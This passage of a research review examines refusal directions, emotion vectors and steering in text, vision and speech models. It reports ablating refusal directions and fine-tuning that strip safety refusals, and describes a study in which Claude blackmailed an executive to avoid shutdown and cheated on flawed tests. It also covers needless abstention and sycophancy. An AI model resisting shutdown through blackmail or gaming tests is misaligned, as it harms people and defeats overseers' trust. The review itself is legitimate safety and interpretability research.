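Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, used a comparison that does not need shared coordinates. They gave 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions to text models from four families and asked whether the same prompts had similar activations in each model. Their measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). If the rows of X and Y are two models' activations for the same prompts, with the mean of each column subtracted, then

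CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A rotated copy of a model would score 1. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen-2.5-7B all had higher scores with one another than in any run where the researchers shuffled the prompts. That is a low bar, since models could pass it by grouping prompts by topic or style. Within each model, the harmful and benign groups were also about equally far apart, at 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations along a direction tested on new prompts.

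The models looked less alike when Lee and colleagues ablated three directions and counted refusals of 100 harmful requests. The directions were the difference in means, the direction along which activations vary most, and one along which they vary much more in the chat model than in its base model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only ablating the difference in means had a clear effect, lowering refusals from 86% to 68%. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the difference in means had no clear effect, but ablating the direction of greatest variation lowered refusals from 14% to 2%. None of the three had a clear effect in Gemma-2-9B, which still refused at least 92% of the requests.

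These differences may come as much from the test as from the models. Llama refused only 14% of requests before any intervention, so its result rests on 12 prompts. Removing a direction with large variance can also disturb a model in unrelated ways. Removing Llama's fourth-largest direction of variation more than doubled refusals, to 32%. The random control could not reveal such disturbances, because removing a random direction barely changes the activation.

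Lee and colleagues also ablated each direction at only one layer, so later layers could restore it. Arditi and colleagues removed theirs at every layer and found an effective direction in all 13 of their models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* directly contradicts the *SKIN-DEEP* result for Gemma-2-9B. It reports that removing one safety-derived direction eliminated most of the model's safety refusals, and that Llama and Qwen had similar refusal rates after removal. The test used prompts that Gemma had refused, so the Llama and Qwen figures lack a proper baseline. Even so, Gemma's apparent resistance in *SKIN-DEEP* is unlikely to be a fixed property of its family.

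Lee and colleagues combined their measurements into a score meant to predict how easily fine-tuning would weaken a model's refusals. At each layer, the score is the product of the separation between harmful and benign prompts, the layer's relative depth, and 1 minus the absolute cosine between their contrastive direction and the difference in means. They tested it on five initially safe models. After fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, four answered every harmful request in the test, while Gemma, which had the lowest score, answered 68%. But Gemma answered every request after fine-tuning on 10 to 150 examples, so the evidence for the score comes from one model at one fine-tuning set size.

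### How separable is refusal in three vision-language models?

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) measured unnecessary caution, rather than refusal of harmful requests, in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision. Each model answered 2,000 harmless questions about images from each of three benchmarks, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to abstain unless the evidence was clear. On VQA-v2, a general set of questions about photographs, the cautious instruction raised the abstention rate from 0% to 32% in Qwen3-VL, from 0% to 13% in LLaVA and from 7% to 44% in Phi-3-Vision.

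Gupta and Chakraborty computed a direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation for answered questions from the average for abstentions, using the cautious instruction for both. They then plotted how far the instruction moved each group along that direction. In Qwen3-VL, abstentions moved much further than answered questions from the middle layers onward. The gap was smaller in LLaVA, and the two curves largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that refusal is clearly separable in Qwen3-VL, moderately so in LLaVA and least in Phi-3-Vision.

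The overlapping curves are weaker evidence than they appear. The plots show changes, so the distance between the two curves is

gap with the cautious instruction − gap with the ordinary instruction

The gap between the groups with the cautious instruction defines the direction, so it cannot be zero. If the curves overlap, the gap must have been about as large with the ordinary instruction. The direction in Phi-3-Vision may therefore partly separate hard questions from easy ones, with the instruction moving both groups equally. Separate plots of the positions also overlap most in Phi-3-Vision, so the ranking may be right. But the paper gives no separability statistic, such as the gap between the groups divided by the spread within them, and the models' activations differ in scale.

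Separability also only loosely predicted the effect of steering. On VQA-v2, steering away from abstention lowered the abstention rate from 32% to 9% in Qwen3-VL but only from 44% to 33% in Phi-3-Vision, consistent with their separability ranking. But on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in the image, it lowered Phi-3-Vision's abstention rate from 36% to 10%, and correct answers rose from 55% to 85%, even though the two groups overlap in that model.

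The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers used the same directions in all three models. It says at one point that they estimated the directions once, from Qwen3-VL. If they used those vectors in every model, the results would be very surprising, given the coordinate problem and because Phi-3-Vision's activations have fewer dimensions. More likely, they computed new directions for each model, or the description refers only to transfer between benchmarks.

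### Architecture, post-training or depth?

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways, including size, pretraining data, image encoder and post-training (the later training that turns a base model into an assistant), so a difference between their refusal directions is not necessarily due to architecture. Architecture is also a less obvious explanation than training because the Llama, Mistral and Qwen decoders have quite similar designs.

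Some evidence that post-training affects refusal directions comes from models with the same base architecture. Lee and colleagues measured which layer separated harmful and benign prompts the most in several 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The separation peaked at layer 22 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, layer 13 in Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral and layer 1 in Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral. They note that an early peak may reflect the format of the input rather than harmfulness, but even the two later peaks are nine layers apart. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about "Mistral" depending on which of these models they studied.

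*Beyond Shallow Alignment* gives a more controlled comparison by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each: supervised fine-tuning to imitate good replies, the same fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which trains the model to prefer good replies to bad ones. Models fine-tuned from the same base normally keep similar coordinates, so the raw cosines between their refusal directions are meaningful.

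In all three base models, each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were always closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two was still 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers. Part of the difference from reasoning-based training could come from token position. At the end of the prompt, a model trained to reason first is about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse or answer, so activations from that position would reflect different tasks.

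The researchers also looked for the components that carry refusal by replacing one component's output on a harmful prompt with its output on a harmless one and measuring how much the model's preference for refusing changed. In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head after supervised fine-tuning, but an MLP after reasoning-based training. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training, so the type of component seemed to come from the base model. In Gemma, many components had similar effects after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, and their ranking changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts.

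Training method also affected behaviour more than base model did. On a set of adversarial requests, the average rate of harmful replies was 42% after supervised fine-tuning, 40% after reasoning-based training and 15% after ORPO. Averaged over training methods, it was 38% for Llama, 29% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen. ORPO used a different set of prompts with more safety examples, so its advantage is not entirely due to the method.

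The choice of which layers to steer can matter just as much. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, steering toward refusal at layers 22 to 26 lowered the rate of harmful replies from 36% to 17%. The same steering strength at a later set of layers lowered it only from 38% to 33%. In Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell from 33% to 6% with steering at one set of layers and from 31% to 20% at another. But steering at the more effective set also lowered Qwen's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 59% to 30%, so some of the drop in harmful replies may come from lost ability.

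The audit's results allow a rough comparison of the effects of depth and model choice. In the main test of the image-conditioning shift, depth accounts for 78% of the variance in gains across the 15 combinations and model choice for 14%. In the run that compared defences, depth accounts for 27% and model choice for 61%, mainly because Pixtral's gains held up while most of the others fell sharply. The more important factor therefore changed between runs, even though the models, layers and defence were the same. To separate the causes, researchers would need to give several base models the same image encoder and the same set of post-training methods, then measure each version at many depths and repeat the runs.

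## How do affect directions differ across modalities and model families?

Cosines between directions from separately trained models are mostly uninformative, because the models do not share coordinates. But each model has a vector for every emotion, so researchers can compare the relationships among those vectors instead. If fear lies close to surprise and far from happiness in both models, the models arrange those emotions similarly, even if their fear vectors are perpendicular.

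Xing and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B in this way. Their dataset, Cross-Modal Emotion Stimuli (CMES), covers anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus a neutral class, and draws on seven sources. Three are sets of stories generated by Gemini, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL, each with about 1,200 stories per class. The other four are sets of images. Two of these, AffectNet and RAF-DB, are existing collections of photographs of real faces, and the other two are synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. Each image source has 3,000 examples per class except RAF-DB, which has 281 to 500.

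The researchers applied the recipe described in the first section to all 21 combinations of model and source. Subtracting the six-emotion mean removes what the examples of each emotion have in common, such as being stories or faces. Removing enough of the main neutral directions to cover at least half of the neutral variance should take out variation unrelated to emotion, such as a photograph's lighting. Only Ministral-3 provides a full test across families, because InternVL3.5's language decoder is based on Qwen3.

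### The examples matter more than the model

Two measures can compare sets of vectors that use different coordinates. One is linear CKA, which *SKIN-DEEP* used in the previous section. Here the rows of each matrix are the six emotion vectors instead of activations for prompts. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distances between all 15 pairs of emotions in each set and takes the rank correlation between the two lists. Suppose anger–disgust, anger–fear and disgust–fear have distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 in one model and 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 in another. The distances are in the same order in both models, so the RSA score for these three pairs is 1.

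| What changes | What stays the same | Median CKA | Median RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Source of examples | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Source of examples | Model | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The CKA figures need a baseline. Six random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost equally far apart, and six emotion vectors are not very different from that arrangement. If λ₁ to λ₅ are the shares of an emotion set's variance along its principal components (its main directions of variation), its CKA with six equally spaced vectors is

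1 / √(5 × (λ₁² + … + λ₅²))

With the published shares, random directions would give between 0.80 and 0.94 for the 21 sets. The median of 0.90 across sources is therefore no better than random, but the 0.99 across models is. RSA has a baseline of about zero, so its median of 0.66 shows that different sources produce partly similar relationships.

RAF-DB accounts for much of the disagreement between sources. In each model, the median RSA between RAF-DB and another source is only 0.04, whereas the other sources reach 0.75 with one another. The RAF-DB geometry is similar in all three models, with disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas AffectNet has disgust near anger and fear near surprise. When Xing and colleagues ranked RAF-DB test images by their similarity to Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, only 8% of the top 50 were labelled disgust, while 46% were labelled happy and 44%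 neutral. On AffectNet, the equivalent figure was 80%.

The RAF-DB vectors still contain information about disgust. A classifier that subtracted the average activation and chose the best match among the six vectors identified 60% of RAF-DB's disgusted faces. The two collections may contain different kinds of disgusted expression, so a model's "disgust vector" depends partly on which collection the researcher used.

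The comparison is slightly biased towards agreement between models, because all three models received the same examples and so share some sampling error, whereas no two sources share examples. Most sources have thousands of examples, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Valence is steadier than arousal

The first principal component of an emotion set usually tracks human ratings of valence, and the second sometimes tracks arousal. Across the 21 sets, the median correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.58 for arousal. With only six emotions, even unrelated numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.38, so 0.58 is weak evidence that the second component tracks arousal.

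The correlation with human arousal ratings also depended heavily on the source of the examples. Averaged over the three models, it was 0.22 for synthetic portraits, 0.28 for Qwen3-Max's stories, 0.80 for Qwen3-VL's stories and 0.89 for RAF-DB. RAF-DB had the best result for arousal but the worst for valence (0.53) and the most unusual relationships among emotions. When the researchers selected clearer examples by keeping only those that Qwen3-VL labelled correctly, the arousal correlations rose to around 0.8 for Qwen3-Max's stories but fell to between 0.59 and 0.66 for Qwen3-VL's own.

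Studies of text models use many more emotions, which makes their correlations more reliable. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) computed 171 emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at three sizes. Among the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.71 to 0.78, and the second with arousal at 0.36 to 0.67. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found valence concentrated on the first component but arousal spread over several later ones, which may explain the weaker arousal correlations.

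Instruction tuning changed the Gemma 2 geometry very little. Hollowell planned nine comparisons in advance, each between models of different sizes or between base and tuned versions, and the similarities among the 171 vectors agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99) in all nine. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that post-training can noticeably move the refusal direction, but it compared individual directions, which can move even when the relationships among them stay the same.

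Model families can differ more in the depth at which valence appears than in how strongly it appears. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) extracted the same 171 emotions from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. The peak correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. But two-thirds of the way through the decoder, the depth that Xing and colleagues and Hollowell both used, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.69 in Apertus and at most 0.10 in Gemma. Measuring only at that depth would therefore miss Gemma's valence axis.

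With Gemma's own stories, the first component's correlation with valence in Gemma fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17, yet the overall arrangement of the emotions changed only gradually between layers. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, so another difference between emotions may have begun to account for more variation than valence, even though valence was still represented. The source of the stories mattered for arousal here too, as its correlation never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma with Gemma's stories. Each model wrote only nine stories per emotion, so small differences between layers may be noise.

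### Text and image vectors differ in direction but steer alike

Within a single model, Xing and colleagues found cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 between the text and image vectors for the same emotion. These values are far above chance but correspond to angles of 72 to 81 degrees. Modality is not the only cause of the difference, since vectors from two image sources had cosines as low as 0.30. Vectors from two sets of stories were closer, at 0.60 to 0.71.

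To test whether the vectors had similar effects, the researchers added them to the activations at every image token while the model processed an image of a face. Each added vector had half the average length of the residual stream vectors. They asked the model how the person felt, began the answer with "They feel", and measured the change in the log-probability of words such as "angry" and "afraid". This measures the emotion the model attributes to the face, not an emotional state in the model.

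In Qwen3-VL, text and image vectors had almost the same effect on AffectNet, although their cosine similarity was only 0.25. Image vectors raised the log-probability of the chosen emotion by an average of 4.96, which multiplies its probability by about 140, and lowered that of the other five emotions by an average of 1.43. Text vectors raised the chosen emotion by 4.77 and lowered the others by 1.09. Random directions of equal length raised the chosen emotion by 0.19 and the others by 0.24. Text and image vectors also had similar effects in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3.

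Strong steering may make the two kinds of vector look more alike than they are. The image vectors produced a third of their full effect at one-fifth of the strength, so the effect levels off as strength increases. A somewhat less potent vector could therefore have a similar effect at high strength.

Several further tests in Qwen3-VL clarify what the vectors change:

- **Other attributes:** steering changed the predicted emotion in 47% of RAF-DB images but the predicted gender in only 2%.
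- **Related judgements:** anger and fear vectors made the model more likely to call the scene dangerous, and the happiness vector made it more likely to call it safe, so the effect is not limited to emotion words.
- **Other people:** the vectors also changed the model's answers about how the assistant or an absent third party felt. On AffectNet, the gain was about 1.6 for each, compared with 2.4 for the person in the picture.
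- **Actual answers:** disgust steering made "disgusted" the top answer for only 32 of 3,500 images, while the other five emotions succeeded on 14% to 60%.

Removing the five-dimensional space spanned by the emotion vectors lowered accuracy on AffectNet from 98.6% to 78.1%. The model evidently uses this space to recognise emotions but can also use other information. Removing a random five-dimensional space had no such effect, though random ablations are weak controls.

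### How emotion information moves through the model

The same emotion vector can have different effects at different tokens and layers. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced where Qwen3-VL-4B carries emotional information from a picture. They used an image generator to make a copy of each emotional image with the emotion removed. The model then continued a neutral passage, such as one about finding a piece of paper in a pocket, given one of the two images.

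The researchers copied activations from the emotional run into the neutral run and measured how much more often the continuation expressed the emotion. In layers 0 to 7, copying the image tokens had the largest effect (a gain of 15.0%). In layers 8 to 18, copying the text tokens before the last one had the largest effect (16.2%), and from layer 19 onward, copying the last token did (17.3%). Emotional information therefore seems to pass from the image to the question text and then to the position where the reply begins.

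Xing and colleagues' results from the 8-billion-parameter version fit this account fairly well. Adding an emotion vector to the image tokens raised the chosen emotion's log-probability by 5.3 to 6.0 at the layers they tested between 9 and 24, but by only 1.2 at layer 31. The strong effect at layer 24 suggests that the model still uses the image tokens well after the last token becomes important.

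Zhang and colleagues also tested which attention heads moved activations toward the emotion direction. Heads that affected the direction at layer 19 were mostly specific to one emotion or shared among sadness, anger and fear. Heads that affected it at the final layer tended to be shared by all four emotions studied, including happiness.

They then strengthened the selected heads and related neurons, which raised the average score on nine emotion-recognition datasets from 58.1 to 64.8. The gains were smaller in the 8-billion-parameter version (2.2 points) and in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (3.7 points). The control results make the case for these particular heads less clear. On the MER2023 dataset, strengthening only the selected heads raised the score from 53.9 to 59.1, but strengthening the same number of random heads raised it to 56.4, nearly half the gain.

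### Emotion directions in speech

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli found directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for each emotion. To separate emotion from voice, Kuli computed each direction from five of the ten recorded speakers and compared it with directions from the other five.

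Across the two groups of speakers, the anger direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and the happiness direction had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness was distinct, with a cosine with itself 0.58 higher than its cosine with the next closest emotion. Some of the similarity between emotions may come from subtracting neutral speech from each one, since a shared reference can produce cosines of about 0.5 on its own. Xing and colleagues subtract the mean of all six emotions instead, so their cosines between emotions are not comparable with Kuli's.

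Steering produced a similar pattern, although the outcome was a separate classifier's rating of the emotion in Moshi's voice rather than the label given to a face. Steering toward sadness gave an average probability of 0.65 for "sad". Steering toward anger gave 0.18 for "angry" but 0.33 for "happy", and steering toward surprise gave 0.14 for "surprised" but 0.46 for "happy". Four random directions of equal size had little effect. A linear classifier at layer 24 separated anger, happiness and surprise with 68% accuracy, twice the chance rate, so the model does distinguish these emotions internally.

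Kuli then removed some or all of the component that the four directions share. Removing half of it raised the probability of "angry" from 0.18 to 0.29, above that of "happy", but lowered the probability of "surprised" from 0.14 to 0.04. Removing all of it made steering toward anger fail almost completely. The shared component therefore interferes with anger steering but also contributes to it.

### Mapping vectors from one model to another

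Separately trained models need an alignment map before their vectors can be compared directly. Xing and colleagues gave the same images to two models and recorded a pair of activations for each image. With the centred activations as the rows of X and X′, they looked for the rotation or reflection R that brings the two closest together:

minimise ‖XR − X′‖², subject to RᵀR = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution is R = ABᵀ, where A and B come from the singular value decomposition XᵀX′ = AΣBᵀ. An emotion vector v from the first model then becomes vR in the second. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the second model was a copy of the first rotated by a quarter turn, fitting R to ordinary paired inputs would recover the rotation and correctly map the fear direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). Because R preserves every angle, it cannot make two different arrangements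 of emotions match.

A researcher can also fit the map R to the emotion vectors, but then needs to test it on an emotion left out of the fit. Fitting and testing on the same six pairs gave cosines of about 0.87 even when random directions replaced one set of vectors. Xing and colleagues therefore fitted R to five emotions and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each emotion in turn. They compared the average cosine with results from 500 random shuffles of the labels.

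Between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, this leave-one-emotion-out test gave cosines of 0.13 to 0.45 across the seven sources, compared with near zero without a map. All seven results were more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. Between text and image vectors within one model, all 27 comparisons that didn't involve RAF-DB passed the same threshold, with cosines of 0.29 to 0.53, but only four of the nine that did involve it passed.

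When models read the same stories, shared vocabulary alone might be enough to make their emotion directions match. Hollowell fitted linear maps between Gemma 2 models and found that an emotion left out of the fit typically landed nearest its own counterpart among all 171 emotions. But maps between vectors built from the models' embedding tables, which store a fixed vector for each token and ignore context, did at least as well. Shared vocabulary cannot explain the text–image results in the same way, since the photographs contain no story words.

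Xing and colleagues next fitted a map from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, without using emotion vectors or emotion labels. This map raised the average cosine between matching AffectNet vectors from zero to 0.47. A map fitted on 3,000 neutral faces raised it to 0.70. The table shows how log-probabilities on AffectNet faces changed when they added the transferred vectors to Qwen3-VL's image tokens.

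| Vectors added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with its own image vectors | Chosen emotion | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own image vectors | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Its own text vectors | 0.25 | +4.77 | −1.09 |
| Ministral-3 image vectors, no map | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3 image vectors, ImageNet map | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3 image vectors, neutral-face map | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
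| InternVL3.5 image vectors, no map | 0.71 | +4.83 | −1.32 |
| InternVL3.5 image vectors, neutral-face map | 0.83 | +4.46 | −1.01 |

The ImageNet map recovered about two-thirds of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own vectors. A random rotation recovered none of it, so the gain comes from matching the two coordinate systems. More images would probably improve the map, because 3,000 cannot fully determine a 4,096-dimensional rotation, and the cosine was only 0.14 with 100 images. InternVL3.5's vectors worked without a map, as expected given its related decoder. Mapping them raised their cosine with Qwen3-VL's vectors but slightly weakened their effect.

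### A shared emotion subspace

If vectors at large angles to each other can steer a model in the same way, they may share a component that causes most of the effect. Xing and colleagues looked for this component by rotating the vectors from all three models into a common frame, then averaging them for each emotion across models and sources. The differences among the six averages span a shared emotion subspace with at most five dimensions.

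Emotion accounted for about a third of the variation among the aligned vectors. Average differences between models and between modalities each accounted for less than 1%, and most of the rest came from differences between sources and from interactions. The researchers then split each of Qwen3-VL's image vectors into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. At equal length, the inside part raised the chosen emotion's log-probability by 5.39, the original vector by 4.96, and the outside part by 1.00.

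This helps explain the low cosines between text and image vectors. If both have a cosine of 0.5 with a common direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.25. Steering along either would still move the activation equally far along the common direction. However, the split is not an independent test, because Qwen3-VL's vectors were among those used to define the subspace.

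Gemma-3 is a stricter test because the researchers did not use it to build the subspace. The residual streams of its 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions also differ in width from those of the other models, so the map had to change the number of dimensions. After conversion by a map fitted on ImageNet, the averaged vectors had cosines of 0.42 and 0.39 with the two versions' own vectors. In the 12-billion version, they raised the chosen emotion's log-probability by 3.35, compared with 3.66 for the model's own vectors and almost no change for random directions. In the 27-billion version, they raised it by 3.16, compared with 4.04 for the model's own vectors. In both versions, the averaged vectors did not lower the log-probabilities of the other emotions on average, so their effect was less selective than in Qwen3-VL.

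The averaged vectors also worked better in Gemma-3 than vectors from any single model. With the neutral-face map, single-model vectors had cosines of 0.70 to 0.75 with the 12-billion-parameter version's own vectors and produced gains of 2.66 to 2.90. The averaged vectors had a lower cosine (0.63) but produced a larger gain (3.59). Averaging probably removes components specific to one model or source, so more of the vector's length is in the part that affects how the model labels a face.

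## Do affect directions change refusal and other safety behaviour?

Steering along an emotion vector changes which emotion a vision-language model attributes to a face. Requests that a model might refuse often have nothing to do with emotion. If affect directions change refusal too, they influence much more than emotion recognition. The best evidence that they change refusal comes from text models.

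### Desperation, calm and blackmail

The best-known demonstration is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic. They computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1,000 stories per emotion, generated with instructions not to use the emotion word or its synonyms. Xing and colleagues later extended this method to images.

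In one test, Claude acted as an email assistant. The company emails showed that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the test used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

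A second experiment used programming tasks that Claude could pass only by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Claude cheated in this way more often when steered toward "desperate" and less often when steered toward "calm". In some runs with more "desperate" steering, it cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so an emotion vector can change a decision without changing the tone of the text.

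Moderate steering toward "angry" raised the blackmail rate, but the rate fell when the steering was stronger because Claude told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with. Looking only at blackmail rates would make the stronger steering seem safer.

The vectors also responded to danger in ordinary requests. When a user asked about taking more of a painkiller, activity along the "afraid" vector rose as the stated dose went from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. Activity along the "angry" vector rose when a user asked for help keeping young, low-income, high-spending customers engaged. Affect could influence refusal through such responses, but on their own they are only correlations.

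*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether these vectors represent emotion concepts. Emotions could also be decoded from averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, and the decoding carried over to new topics. Removing every passage with an emotion word or synonym lowered the averages' score by only about one point, because a story about a desperate man contains many other words that usually occur near "desperate". These findings weaken the claim that the vectors represent emotion concepts, but they do not account for the steering results.

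Replications in open models are less decisive. *Gemotions*, an informal replication in Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail rates of 82% with "calm" added, 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. The rates are in the expected order, but with 100 runs per condition, chance could produce gaps of nearly 10 points. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study of Gemma 3 12B, found that a "desperate versus calm" direction could increase or decrease blackmail, but the direction that reflected the model's decision was resistant to steering.

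### Valence, arousal and refusal

Sun, Yan and colleagues tested refusal directly in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. Using short texts labelled with 27 emotions, they computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral texts from its average on texts with that emotion. They asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word, then used ridge regression to find the two perpendicular axes along which the 27 vectors best matched these ratings.

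Data not used in the fit support the valence axis well, but the arousal axis matches its label less closely. Across 44,728 English words, positions along the valence axis correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.23. Steering neutral prompts toward positive valence also raised the measured arousal of the text by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as steering toward high arousal did (0.50).

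The researchers report that the emotions form a circle in this plane, as they do in a well-known psychological model. They measure this by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of the distances, which gives 4.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.1 in Qwen3-8B and 2.8 in Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would also give about 2.8, so only Llama shows a clear ring.

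Steering along the arousal axis both raised and lowered refusal rates. In Llama, the strongest steering toward low arousal raised refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 86% on one benchmark and from 8% to 86% on another. The strongest steering toward high arousal lowered refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. But at these strengths, 29 to 71% of the replies were broken text. At less than half the strength, almost all replies were intact, but steering toward low arousal raised HarmBench refusals only to 91.5%.

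The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner. The model refused 67.0% of HarmBench requests when pushed toward high arousal and 95.5% when pushed toward low arousal, compared with 89.5% at baseline, and fewer than 1% of its replies were broken. Qwen3-8B showed a similar range, but 17% of its replies were broken at the high-arousal extreme. Both models needed pushes about seven times as large as Llama's.

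Valence steering also affected refusal, but less consistently across benchmarks. Nine random directions had almost no effect. Three of these lay in the valence–arousal plane, which is puzzling because every direction in that plane combines two axes that both affect refusal. The curves might average over directions with opposite effects, which would cancel out.

The angles would not have predicted these results. The refusal direction in Llama is 86.5 degrees from the valence-arousal plane, and its cosine is −0.058 with the valence axis and −0.021 with the arousal axis. Both signs match the behaviour, since lowering valence or arousal tends to increase refusal. But the arousal cosine is about what two random directions would give, even though steering along arousal changed refusal more reliably than steering along valence.

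### Every emotion vector increased refusal

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six of the original emotion vectors. The table shows refusals of harmful requests at a moderate steering strength, alongside the model's own ratings of each emotion on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Vector added | Valence | Arousal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.5% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 96.0% |
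| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 96.0% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 95.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 95.0% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 94.0% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 94.0% |

If refusal depended only on an emotion's place in the valence-arousal plane, joy and excitement should have lowered it, but they did not. The researchers' explanation, that the effects are mixtures of valence and arousal, cannot account for why emotions at opposite ends of the valence axis have the same effect.

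A likelier explanation is a component that all the vectors share. If c is the average of the 27 emotion vectors, each one is

vₑ = c + (vₑ − c)

The first part of each emotion vector, c, separates emotional text from neutral text. The second part separates one emotion from another, and the valence and arousal axes come only from this part. If c promotes refusal, every emotion vector will too. Steering along c alone would test whether c promotes refusal.

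The choice of reference may also explain a conflict with earlier work. Zou and colleagues' happiness vector made a chat model comply more often with harmful requests, whereas this joy vector made Llama refuse more. A "happiness direction" can contrast happiness with neutrality or with other emotions, and these two directions may affect refusal differently.

Arousal steering also changed sycophancy, measured as how often a model's multiple-choice answer matched the user's stated opinion. On political questions, Llama's rate fell from 78% to 61% with lower arousal and rose to 84% with higher arousal. The researchers suggest that arousal promotes compliance in general, including both answering harmful requests and agreeing with the user. The paper gives no sycophancy rates for the Qwen models.

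If sycophancy and failure to refuse both came from a general tendency to comply, reducing sycophancy should also increase refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 models by steering with features from sparse autoencoders. Steering reduced sycophancy but did not consistently increase refusal, and random directions sometimes increased refusal just as much. Arousal may therefore affect sycophancy and refusal through separate mechanisms.

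Steering emotions also often has side effects. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that suppressing positive emotions such as "loving" and "happy" in the Claude study made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues found that positive emotions moved Mistral-7B's answers to policy questions to the left and negative ones moved them to the right. The ranking of parties that best matched its answers stayed the same in all 84 conditions, so whether emotion steering appears to cause political bias depends on which output researchers measure.

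### Refusal words or a judgement of harm?

Sun and colleagues propose that affect steering works through individual words, a mechanism they call lexical mediation. In Llama, 77% of refusals began with "I can't", and no compliant reply did. If such words lie toward low valence and low arousal, steering in that direction makes them more likely. Once the model has written "I can't", a refusal usually follows.

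The direct version of this effect is easy to calculate. A model scores each possible next word t by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector uₜ for that word. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding αa to the activation changes the gap between a refusal word and a compliance word by

α (u_refusal − u_compliance) · a

Because the change is the same for every request, it should push harmless requests toward refusal as well as harmful ones, as the strong steering did.

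To test whether these words mattered, the researchers recorded the scores of 21 typical refusal and compliance words at the start of the reply and held those scores fixed for the rest of it. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Fixing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. The wording of a refusal evidently helps sustain it.

Fixing those words' scores weakened refusal with or without steering, so this result does not show that steering works through those words. The gap between steered and unsteered refusal rates grew from 3.5 points (90.0% against 86.5%) to 18 points (44.0% against 26.0%) when the scores were fixed. If steering was already on when the researchers recorded the scores, the fixed values would include its effect, and the test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

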